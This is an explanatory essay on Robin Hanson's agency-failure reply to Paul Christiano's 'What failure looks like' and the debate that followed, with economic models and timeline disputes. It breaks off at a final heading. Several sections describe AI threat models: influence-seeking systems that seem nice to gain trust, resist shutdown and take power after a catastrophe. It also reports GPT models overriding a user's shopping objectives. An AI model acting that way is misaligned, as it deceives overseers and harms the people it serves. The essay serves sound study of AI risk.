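# Robin Hanson's "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?" and the dispute with Paul Christiano

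## Christiano's scenario of a gradual loss of control

On 17 March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that humanity could lose control of its future to AI gradually, without a sudden takeover by any one machine. The economist Robin Hanson replied that April with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that Christiano was describing the ordinary problems people have with those they hire, and that the large economic literature on these problems gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

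In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a person or group (the principal) relies on a person, firm or AI system (the agent) to do something for them. If a homeowner hires a roofer who would take the job for $4,000, he may be able to charge $5,000 because neither she nor rival roofers who might have undercut him can see how much work it involves. The extra $1,000 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the least it would accept because others cannot see all it knows and does. Agency failure occurs when the principal gets less of what she wants because the agent is hard to monitor, as when the roofer also leaves out the waterproof layer under the tiles, where nobody will look. Hanson pointed out that a difficult relationship can leave the principal worse off even when the agent gains nothing extra. This would happen if the homeowner trusted no roofer at all and lived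 with the leak.

Christiano's story also depends on how fast AI improves. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasts a "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a slow one, in which progress accelerates continuously and across many places. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would still be faster than anyone alive has seen, and the takeoff is "slow" only in the sense that the world has already changed a great deal by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

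### The conditions on the story

The 2019 scenario describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Christiano defined intent alignment, in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. The scenario also assumes that AI is already in broad use when things go wrong, which becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. With a fast enough takeoff, Christiano expected something closer to the stereotype he was arguing against, in which a powerful, malicious system catches its makers by surprise. He thought the basic problems would be the same in that case but would occur inside one AI lab. Faster progress makes these problems worse, though he was scared even of a transition that takes several years.

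Christiano also did not mean the story to cover every route to disaster. In the comments Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, listed others, including AI propaganda that drives people effectively insane and AI-run companies that merge until one system controls a national economy. Christiano replied that the mergers would compound the risks he had described and that the propaganda was a separate problem. He wrote that he wanted a "business as usual" version so that people could separate objections to there being any risk from objections to aggravating factors like war or a fast takeoff. Hanson's older arguments therefore did not apply to the story. Hanson had disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear that a small, obscure AI might take over the world in a weekend, and Christiano's story does not require such a sudden takeover.

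### Part I: measurable goals crowd out the rest

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Christiano argued that trial and error can't help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice. That depends on whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants, and no quick result shows which attempts to help him succeeded. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well, and needs that understanding even to know what to learn from new data.

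He also thought it was already easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it lets people use trial and error on an enormous scale, testing huge numbers of strategies and searching through vast sets of possible actions. This matters even if human deliberation about the future gets no worse, as long as it improves more slowly than the methods it competes with.

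Christiano expected that people would try to harness these methods by giving them proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, such as profit for value to consumers. Firms that pushed hard enough on profit would eventually get most of it through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Police forces would lower complaints and raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens. Legislation would seem to address real problems while undermining people's ability to perceive them. The case of investors bears most directly on the later dispute. They would own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had made an impact. On paper they may be richer than any investors before them, but they would be unable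 to get anything done with their money.

Christiano argued that people would notice the problems and, for a while, fix them by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses case by case. But as the system grows more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. Eventually large repairs meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. A country that tries to slow the process falls behind economically and militarily. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a time and partly because the system is optimising for the appearance of prosperity, among other things.

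Several commenters asked what AI adds to this. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Part I described what was already happening. Tobias Baumann argued that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano replied that "ML" mostly refers to a few technologies that try many things and do more of what works, and he granted that AI need not have a comparative advantage in measurable goals. This makes Part I a forecast about a particular way of building AI, and the forecast fails if people find a way that serves hard-to-measure goals as well as measurable ones. Rohin Shah half expected this to happen by default, with people using capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

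### Part II: training can select for influence-seeking

Part II is about a different worry, that patterns which tend to expand their own influence come to dominate the systems they are part of unless something competes with them or suppresses them. Christiano's examples of such patterns were organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He used "influence" to mean power over what happens, including control of armies, and later agreed that the word had misled readers into thinking of persuasion.

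Christiano's argument is based on how machine learning works. Training generates many policies (rules for turning what a system observes into what it does) and refines the ones that score well, and people then deploy the best. Eventually some of these policies will involve a detailed understanding of the world. A policy that seeks influence will then also score well, because scoring well gets it kept and used. The score doesn't distinguish it from a policy that does what its designers intended.

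John Maxwell, another commenter, cited a boat-racing game in which an AI collected power-ups and never finished the race. He asked why the system hadn't finished the race to fool its designers, if playing along is such a good route to influence. Christiano answered that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection among random variants, rather than a system working out that influence would serve a goal someone had given it.

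Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while only a narrow set counts as the intended goal, which suggests that influence-seekers are common among possible policies. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to gain by seeking influence. He didn't find this very reassuring, because if a system became that sophisticated while still understanding its goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a slightly better understanding would. On balance he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it. He offered no experiment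 or model to support these judgements.

Testing for good behaviour doesn't obviously help. If people hand more responsibility to the systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice and straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Any effort to suppress influence-seekers depends on the suppressor having information they lack. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the suppressor has to be automated, and the same selection pressure applies to it.

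For a long time nothing terrible happens, and the systems provide useful services and sensible-looking advice. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might steal the money it holds, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. If people handle these cases well, they may never see a medium-sized failure to warn them. Meanwhile dependence grows until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. After that, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack occurs. A few systems malfunction, which enlarges the disturbance and pushes more systems into conditions their training never covered, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. People rebuild after ordinary disasters, but Christiano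 wrote that after this one the influence-seeking systems would still be there and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted the last step because the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and humanity might not recover, but that this doesn't make it likely. Dai replied that similar things have happened without much coordination, as when many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same era, and that today's leaders refrain because a coup would gain them little. Ngo thought the outcome would depend on whether enough systems could coordinate against the rest, which seemed hard to him if each had the power of a company and fairly easy if each had the power of a country. He later reread the post, found it too vague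 to distinguish a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, and lowered his credence in the scenario. His complaint is fair, because the post breaks the selection argument into steps that someone could test but only sketches the collapse at the end.

### Whether the story ends in force

Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording hid how bad the ending was and left readers thinking that no robot armies seize the world in these scenarios. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that presented Part I as human irrelevance and Part II as machines that are very good at persuading people. In Shulman's view, AI systems with badly aligned goals end up controlling the military force that matters and use it to dispossess humanity.

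Christiano agreed that Vox had misread Part II and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. He still didn't want to focus on the robot army. He argued that failure would come before machines could win a clean war against a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail, and that dwelling on the war makes unity look like a solution when it only buys time. He stood by the quieter image in his post of military leaders issuing an order and finding it ignored.

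Christiano and Shulman disagreed more over Part I. Christiano thought people could probably build systems that really avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to take actions predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had written about AI systems corrupting the camera. Christiano answered that in his median outcome, "people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe". He reasoned that if most futures go well, the most likely failures are near misses, in which people have solved enough of the problem to prevent crude tampering and killing for a good while. He accepted that a robot takeover would follow soon after, perhaps within about a year of calendar time, because everything would be moving so fast by then. Shulman thought such halfway states were unstable, because people with fairly well aligned AI would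 use it to fix the remaining problems, and people who had lost the power to fix them would go on to lose nearly everything.

Christiano was not predicting doom, though the gradual loss of control he described may not take long. In the 2021 interview with Filan, he said that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That estimate includes the chance that alignment succeeds. He put the loss close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as it could.

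### Where the story resembles an ordinary agency problem

In the same interview, Filan asked how misaligned AI could be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was "not that bad", but stressed the difference in scale. Machines would do nearly all the important thinking, as if every human had ten bad employees, and some of those employees would be running the armies. His default picture was of a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never produce results, and who can't work out whom to hold accountable.

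Christiano had made the comparison in 2019 too. Near the end of Part I he wrote that, over the short term, the forces taking control from humans "do not look so different" from corporate lobbying against the public interest or "principal-agent problems in human institutions". He allowed that people could reasonably argue about whether AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of corporate shareholders or corrupt officials. Hanson left this passage out of the long extract he quoted, but his reply starts from the same comparison, and he saw no reason for it to hold only over the short term.

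## Hanson's case that the scenario exaggerates an ordinary agency problem

Hanson published *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on 10 April 2019, about three weeks after Christiano's post. He read Christiano as saying that more capable AI systems would take so much more in rents, and serve people so much worse, that people would end up worse off for having them. His objection has four premises and a conclusion:

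1. Agency rents and failures plausibly grow roughly in step with the value of the activity. When people get twice as much done, they lose about twice as much to imperfect agents, and the agents gain about twice as much in rents.
2. Christiano needs rents and failures to grow far faster than that, until more capable agents leave people catastrophically worse off.
3. Economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal.
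4. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who reason correctly in every situation, and the rents and failures in those models are typically modest.
5. Therefore the burden of argument lies on anyone who says that the relation between humans and AI is radically different.

Hanson allowed that something special about AI might still justify Christiano's fear, so his argument is weaker than a claim that Christiano was wrong. He also set aside the possibility that AI systems would earn income, save it and eventually own most capital, which he considered a well-known worry but not Christiano's.

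Hanson linked five works from the literature and noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". A field that large could still have neglected the case at issue, an agent far more capable than its principal. The premise about perfect rationality also supports his case less than it seems to. If every agent in a model reasons perfectly, there is no less intelligent agent for comparison, so the model can't show whether intelligence makes agency problems worse. Most such models also assume a perfectly rational principal, though some economists have studied principals with limited rationality.

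### What makes agents hard to manage

Hanson listed the conditions that economists have found to make agency harder. Problems are worse when more of what the agent knows and does is hidden from the principal and other agents, when information about outcomes is noisy, and when luck further obscures how effort affects results. They are also worse when either side is impatient or averse to risk, when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another, and when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes.

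Intelligence isn't on the list, which is his point. But his argument depends heavily on "all else equal", and several of the listed conditions could change as AI improves. The influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's story hide their motives, and the final collapse happens because many of them fail together. Someone who accepts every item on Hanson's list could still expect smarter AI to be harder to manage if it is also better at hiding its motives and coordinating.

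Hanson addressed the unequal case with the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or when the whole pool of possible advisers becomes more capable. He found it even less obvious that the most capable advisers possible would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspected the opposite. The example appeals to intuition, and it is most persuasive if the reader pictures a kingdom where rival advisers and settled law keep each adviser in check, but advisers have also deposed child monarchs.

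Hanson presented the whole argument as a repeat of one he had made years earlier against Yudkowsky. Economists who study growth have found that most innovations are small and spread across many industries and places. Humans did displace rival species, which couldn't share in human innovations, but since then most of the world has gained from even the largest ones. Yudkowsky answered that a deep conceptual analysis showed why AI would be different. In both disputes Hanson starts from a large body of research and asks the other side to justify an exception. His evidence is stronger on growth, where the research records what happened after past innovations. On agency he relies mainly on what models imply and on the fact that nobody has reported a contrary result.

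### A roofer whose effort nobody sees

A simple standard model illustrates what Hanson had in mind. The homeowner can see whether her new roof stays dry through the winter, but not how carefully the roofer worked. A dry roof is worth 100 to her and a leaking one nothing. Careful work raises the chance of a dry roof from 0.5 to 0.8 and costs the roofer 6 in effort. She can't fine him, so his pay never falls below zero. If she did the job herself, it would be worth 40 to her.

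She offers a bonus that he receives only if the roof stays dry. Care raises his chance of getting it by 0.3, so he takes care only if 0.3 times the bonus is at least 6. The smallest bonus that works is 6/0.3 = 20. He receives it with probability 0.8, so his expected pay is 16. His effort costs him 6, which leaves him a rent of 10. The homeowner expects a roof worth 80, pays 16 and keeps 64. If she could watch him work, she would pay him only 6 and keep 74.

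In general, if care costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, the bonus is *c*/(*q* − *p*) and the rent is *pc*/(*q* − *p*). The table gives the result for the original job and four variations on it.

| Case | Bonus she pays | Roofer's rent | Homeowner keeps | She would keep with perfect monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job | 20 | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| Value and effort cost both double | 40 | 20 | 128 | 148 |
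| Effort costs only 3 | 10 | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Effort costs 12 | none | 0 | 50 | 68 |
| Careless work succeeds with chance 0.6 | none | 0 | 60 | 74 |

When the job doubles in both value and difficulty, everything else doubles too, as Hanson expected. His assumption of proportional growth is a little pessimistic in this model, because the rent doesn't depend on the value of the roof. If a dry roof became worth 200 and care still cost 6, the rent would stay at 10 and she would keep 144. A more capable roofer, meaning one who finds careful work easier, takes a smaller rent and leaves her better off.

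In the row where effort costs 12, agency failure occurs without any rent. To get careful work, she would have to offer a bonus of 40, which would leave her with 48, so she does better to pay no bonus, accept careless work and keep 50. The roofer gains nothing, but she is 18 worse off than if she could watch him.

The last row is less favorable to Hanson. Here the roofer is more capable in a different way, so that even his careless work succeeds 60% of the time. A dry roof is now weaker evidence of care, and the bonus needed to induce careful work rises to 30. Paying that would leave her with 56, so she settles for careless work and keeps 60, less than the 64 she had with the less capable roofer. Even in this simple model, then, a more capable agent can leave the principal worse off, though the loss here is only 4, far from catastrophic.

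Harsher threats make agency cheaper in this example, although Hanson listed them among the things that make it harder. If the homeowner could fine the roofer 10 for a leak and pay him 10 for a dry roof, the roofer would have the same reason to take care, but his expected pay would fall to 6 and his rent would disappear.

The losses stay modest because of the model's assumptions. The worst the roofer can do is work carelessly, and he can't take the house. The homeowner knows the odds and the roofer's costs, eventually finds out whether the roof leaks, and can count on both sides to keep the agreement. She can also do the job herself, so she won't accept any arrangement that leaves her expecting less than 40. By contrast, Christiano's investors can't tell whether their money achieved anything, and in Part II society depends on automated systems it can no longer replace. The model supports Hanson's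 claims about rents as long as its assumptions hold, but it can't show that they would continue to hold.

### What estate agents cost their clients

Economists have also measured agency costs between people. Estate agents know more about the housing market than the sellers who hire them, and they keep only a small part of any increase in price. An agent on a 1.5% commission, for example, would get $150 of an extra $10,000. That gives the agent a reason to persuade clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

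Levitt and Syverson (2008) tested this in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* by comparing houses that estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. After adjusting for observable differences between the houses, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000. An agent on a 1.5% commission who hurries a client gives up less than $170 of that to finish sooner, so most of the client's loss is agency failure and very little is rent.

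One would expect a loss of about this size if Hanson is right. The figure may even be too high, since agents' homes may be better in ways the data don't record, and clients get their money earlier. But it measures the effect of agents knowing more than their clients in one market, where sellers can look up what their neighbours' homes sold for and must sign before a sale goes ahead. Courts also protect sellers against an agent who tries to take the house itself. The study is good evidence that better-informed agents can be worth hiring when clients have such protections, but it has little bearing on agents who could remove those protections.

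### The case for waiting

Hanson ended his post by arguing that even if agency problems with AI turned out to be unusually severe, that would not justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knew the details. He compared this to worrying about cars, television or nuclear weapons in the year 1000, which he thought would have been far too early.

He explained this at length that September in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with a research group that studies the future of AI. He argued that people will know more later and will have more to work with if they save resources now, though an unusual chance to influence events early could outweigh both considerations. Hanson granted that Yudkowsky's sudden takeover would provide such a chance, because nobody could do much once it began, but he thought people overestimated its probability. In his view, Christiano's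 scenario gave a reason to expect bad consequences but not a reason to start work early.

Hanson expected most problems with AI to appear first on a small scale, as car crashes do, so that people could study them and respond. Engineers can search nuclear plants for failures that have never happened because they have a particular design to study. He thought it would have been silly, in the year 1000, to build up a research field on nuclear war. He still wanted a few people to keep asking whether the time had come for such work on AI, and thought a dozen or perhaps a hundred would be enough. He was more bothered that AI took up so much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. He feared that after decades of false alarms the public would ignore a real one.

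Hanson's comparison with the year 1000 depends on how far away the technology is, and in 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. AI researchers often said 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted that answer because it changed with the question. In a survey, researchers gave dates about twice as far off for most people losing their jobs as for computers being able to do nearly everything. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past twenty years and extrapolate from that.

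He also argued that progress comes in many small steps, which makes an early surprise less likely. If human-level AI were two centuries away on average and would arrive in a single leap at an unpredictable time, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of it coming next year. Hanson agreed that this would be enough to justify doing something. But if it takes thousands of small advances and most of them are still missing, the chance for next year is far lower. Bergal (2019), one of Hanson's two interviewers, thought Hanson's long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk.

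Hanson made a concession in the interview that supports this diagnosis. Asya Bergal described Christiano's technical work, in which he assumes that powerful AI will resemble current machine learning and tries to use combinations of AI systems to check slightly smarter ones. Hanson said he had no objection to this strategy if techniques like current machine learning could plausibly reach broad human-level AI within twenty years, but he didn't think this was likely.

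Hanson kept to this view as AI improved. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he added that competition and liability would limit the damage. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would soon notice and replace it, and insurance could cover bystanders harmed by an AI that someone else had failed to control. He admitted that an AI running a whole firm or army might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies, but he thought people already had adequate methods for dealing with human coups. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, from around the time GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

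The same article also gives a reason to doubt his advice to wait. Hanson expected that once human-level AI was as cheap to rent as human workers, the world economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years, and that five years would bring more change than the previous three hundred. People who deal with problems as they appear would then have very little time for each one. Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, partly answered this by predicting that the transition to such growth would take about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. He thought that was plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. This is close to Christiano's slow takeoff, so the two disagree less about how fast the change would be than about when it would happen and what people would notice during it.

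In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson treated disputes over AI art and students' use of AI as new instances of old arguments about who deserves credit for work. By October 2026 he was writing mostly about morality and cultural drift.

Others' forecasts have moved far from his. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that AI would soon be rapidly improving itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

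Such predictions are unstable, and Hanson could reasonably say he has seen similar excitement before. But if the experts who changed their minds in 2026 are even roughly right, human-level AI will arrive well within the thirty years he offered to bet on. His comparison with the year 1000 would then be hard to defend, since a field may well need two or three decades to develop.

His advice to work on concrete systems now supports research he once considered premature. In 2019 he said it was a fine time to work on problems that already existed, such as deepfakes and computer security. AI agents that buy things and write software for their users now exist too. In 2023 a researcher commenting on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* pointed to an early experiment of this kind, *Of Models and Tin-Men* by Phelps and Ranson. Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found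 that both models overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the experimenters changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

Hanson argued in 2023 that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves and act on hidden plans. That objection is weaker against agents that carry out long tasks, though they may still differ from whatever eventually runs companies and armies. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argued, contrary to Hanson, that the answers will come only when it is too late. He put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Waiting might fail in this way partly because, as Christiano worries, no medium-sized failure would come as a warning.

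## Whether humans lose through bad service or through a shrinking share of power

In the comments under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Christiano replied that his scenario didn't differ much from the worry Hanson had set aside, that AI systems would eventually control most capital. He had described people losing the ability to influence where their society goes, until their values were one force among many and not a particularly strong one.

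Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents. He said it didn't. Ordinary rents are enough to make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, previously the only superpower, then face a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms too, and they would fall behind only relative to AI systems or to other people who used AI better. Christiano counted this as a loss because people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth. They would become worse off in absolute terms only if a war or a race for scarce resources followed.

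Even modest rents could have this effect. Suppose AI agents manage all of people's capital and keep a tenth of what it earns, while the agents' own capital earns the full return. If both sides reinvest everything, people's capital grows at 0.9 times the rate of the whole economy. By the time the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, people's share has fallen from 100% to *G*^(−0.1). After thousandfold growth, people are about 500 times richer and own half of everything. If people instead spend half their income while AI systems save all of theirs, people become about 22 times richer over the same period but end up with only 11% of the total. The agents never take more than a tenth of the return on people's capital, so a single year's accounts would not look alarming.

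The calculation assumes that AI systems can own things and keep what they gain. Hanson told Carlier and Davidson that most of the wealth AI generates could go to its owners, just as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Christiano agreed that computers won't get rich merely by being superhuman, and that any riches would come from agency rents. But a system that people switch off after each task can't easily keep its gains. Copying an AI system is also far easier than training another worker, and competition among the copies might hold rents down. Wei Dai asked why competition wouldn't eliminate rents, and Carlier and Davidson then withdrew a statement that agents would inevitably extract some. They still found it very plausible that AI agents would extract rents, because competition is almost never perfect.

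### The neighbouring kingdom

Christiano also answered Hanson's child monarch example, arguing that the child is made worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. Both the competition between the kingdoms and the internal organisation needed to keep up become too complex for the child to understand. The child has to defer more and more to advisers and so loses influence, even though hiring the best adviser available may still be the right choice at every step.

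Hanson reasonably asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both end up worse off because the agents they can hire have become more capable. If both kingdoms get better advisers, neither necessarily gains a military advantage, and both may be better governed. But both rulers lose their understanding of what their advisers do in their name. A model that measured only each kingdom's wealth would leave out that loss.

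Hanson also thought Christiano was changing the subject. He wrote that the fear of falling behind in relative wealth is very old, whereas Christiano had presented his worry as a newer one. Christiano's original essay described people getting what they measure instead of what they want, and machines that seem helpful while subtly gaining influence over them. Hanson called these agency problems. The essay largely fits that description, since its deceived investors are victims of agency failure by any ordinary definition.

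Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading "seems reasonable without further clarification". They had taken phrases in the essay such as "People really will be getting richer for a while" to suggest that life would later get worse in absolute terms. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on their draft, seems to have read it the same way. He objected that since the industrial revolution people have relied on ever more proxies and optimised them ever more heavily, while life has kept getting better. This is good evidence against the idea that heavy use of proxies makes people poorer, but weaker evidence about whether people lose influence, because throughout that period humans were the ones who noticed when a proxy had gone wrong and replaced it.

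Hanson and Christiano also disagreed about property rights. Christiano wrote that they "aren't that secure", especially in space. He thought that if AI systems greatly outcompete humans, humans will probably lose their influence over the stars even if their output rises. He had no strong view on how likely outright war was and didn't think it mattered much to the scenario. Hanson replied that people haven't bothered to define property rights in space because they can barely use them, and will work harder to define and protect them once they become valuable. That may well be true, but by then AI systems could be doing most of the work in space, and humans might have little say in what the rights are.

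### Retirement under the law

Hanson had explained years earlier why a smaller share of power didn't trouble him much. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he asked readers to imagine being forced to move to another country. They would want cheap goods, people who valued their skills, and laws that protected them from theft and violence. They wouldn't look for a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or choose one by how its people answered a survey about values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about whether people there valued their skills, but just as much about the law.

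He thought humans would be in the retiree's position once robots were vastly more capable than people. Humans would have few skills to offer, but their property could provide a "retirement income" large enough to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a vast, rich universe. This depends on robots keeping peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. His reasoning is presumably that robots who robbed humans would weaken rules that also protected their own property.

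Hanson preferred law to fixed values for later generations too. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems would always keep certain benign values and pass them on to any systems they created. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argued that this would require extremely strict control over every later generation. He thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

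For someone who mainly wants humans to be safe and comfortable, Christiano's scenario without a war looks much like this retirement. One commenter on Hanson's 2019 post suggested that the two disagreed because Hanson was mostly concerned with the difference between a comfortable retirement and a collapse of property rights, while Christiano, like the commenter, was more concerned with the difference between retirement and a future shaped mainly by human values. The commenter guessed that Hanson saw little chance of achieving such a future and valued it only slightly more than retirement.

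If retired humans own a thousandth of the reachable universe, they may live splendidly, but someone else decides what happens in the rest. How bad this is depends partly on what AI systems would do with the rest. Another commenter pointed out that someone who values any conscious being's enjoyable experiences might be fairly happy with a universe run by AI, but someone who values particular human activities probably wouldn't be. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their share of influence rather than the total amount they have. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so one party's gain in influence is another's loss.

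Hanson's retirees also depend on the robots' law protecting them. A society can protect property among its own members while taking it from others, as European settlers did in North America. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, used game theory to argue that current law makes conflict between humans and AI likely. In their models, each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would do great damage. They proposed reducing this danger by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that corporations have, including to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm. If this worked, it would make Hanson's peaceful retirement more likely. It could also speed up the loss of power that worries Christiano, because an AI system that can legally own property can keep its rents and invest them.

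### What agency models leave out

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the main loss in Christiano's scenario falls outside the principal-agent relationship. In their example, an agent uses the money she earned to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. This is disastrous for the principal, but it isn't part of the agency rent. Similarly, AI systems could do their assigned work for ordinary rents and later use their wealth to steer the future or fight humans. Agency models can help estimate how much the systems would gain from the work, but they don't cover what the systems would do with those gains. The principal-agent literature therefore gives no reason to accept or reject Christiano's scenario.

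Hanson objected that he had never called the literature strong evidence against very high rents, and had only made a claim about who bore the burden of argument. He had also told Christiano that understanding the consequences of agency failure was "kind of the point of that literature". This is true of consequences within the job, such as how much a homeowner loses when her roof leaks, but the models don't cover how the roofer spends his pay.

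Carlier and Davidson thought the size of rents mattered, because AI systems that could extract almost none probably wouldn't gain much influence over the future this way. They thought it would be useful for economists to build new models to estimate these rents, since there seemed to be no work on rents extracted by AI.

### Whether people could enforce the terms

Hanson's example reminded Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, of real child monarchs. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), he recalled that Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Armstrong added that advisers have deposed many adult rulers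 too.

Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in settings where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, so Hanson's case depends on institutions or rivals preventing AI systems from abusing their power. Armstrong thought people couldn't count on these checks and that the question needed its own investigation, though he didn't try to prove that the checks would fail.

Contract enforceability is the assumption that courts or other institutions will make an agent keep the agreed terms. Carlier and Davidson quoted a textbook, *Contract Theory*, which takes as its standard case an economy where courts perfectly enforce any lawful contract. When Rohin Shah raised a similar concern, Hanson replied that the agency literature usually doesn't model norms and laws. But as a commenter pointed out, a model can depend on laws without including them explicitly. For example, the roofer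 model has no judge in it, but it describes a setting where a judge would stop the roofer from taking the house.

Hanson also replied to Armstrong that although history contains many agency failures, including some with smart agents, a few examples hardly show that smarter agents cause larger problems on average. A critic on LessWrong also complained of selection bias, because a list of deposed children leaves out those who kept their thrones. The critic thought it would be more useful to compare how often child and adult rulers fall. If child rulers don't fall more often, that is some evidence that a wider gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't make betrayal more likely. Nobody in the exchange supplied the figures. They would be worth having, but they might not carry over to AI, because even a very clever regent needs other people to carry out a coup, and a sufficiently capable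 AI system might not.

Another reader thought Hanson was wrong to focus on averages. More capable agents might usually achieve more but do far more damage when they fail. A ruler could then be right to expect a better result from a smarter adviser, even though a world full of such advisers would face a higher risk of catastrophe.

Carlier and Davidson gave a different reason, credited to Garfinkel, to expect enforceable terms. If people couldn't hold AI systems to their agreements, they would quickly realise this and stop using them. People could also use powerful AI to enforce agreements with other AI systems. Carlier and Davidson accepted that enforcement would be implausible if a very fast takeoff left human institutions too weak to punish an AI. They didn't expect self-interest to make such an AI keep its agreements. People often keep agreements because they want to deal with each other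 again, but an AI too strong for the police to control could instead coerce humans, copy itself to do the work or cooperate with other AI systems.

A commenter doubted that people would stop so promptly. People learn by trial and error which systems to distrust, and that fails if a system behaves well until it no longer has to. They might also notice that they can't enforce the terms and carry on anyway, because the losses so far are small compared with the benefits. Most people in Part I of Christiano's story are getting richer, so they have little reason to stop. In Part II, influence-seeking systems first earn trust by behaving well. Garfinkel's argument works best against AI that cheats early and visibly, which isn't the kind Christiano was most worried about.

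Another commenter thought Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally, because people will direct an AI mainly by setting its motivations, which the AI will have reason to preserve. But this assumes that people can set those motivations correctly, and Christiano describes what happens when they can't.

### When nobody needs human labour

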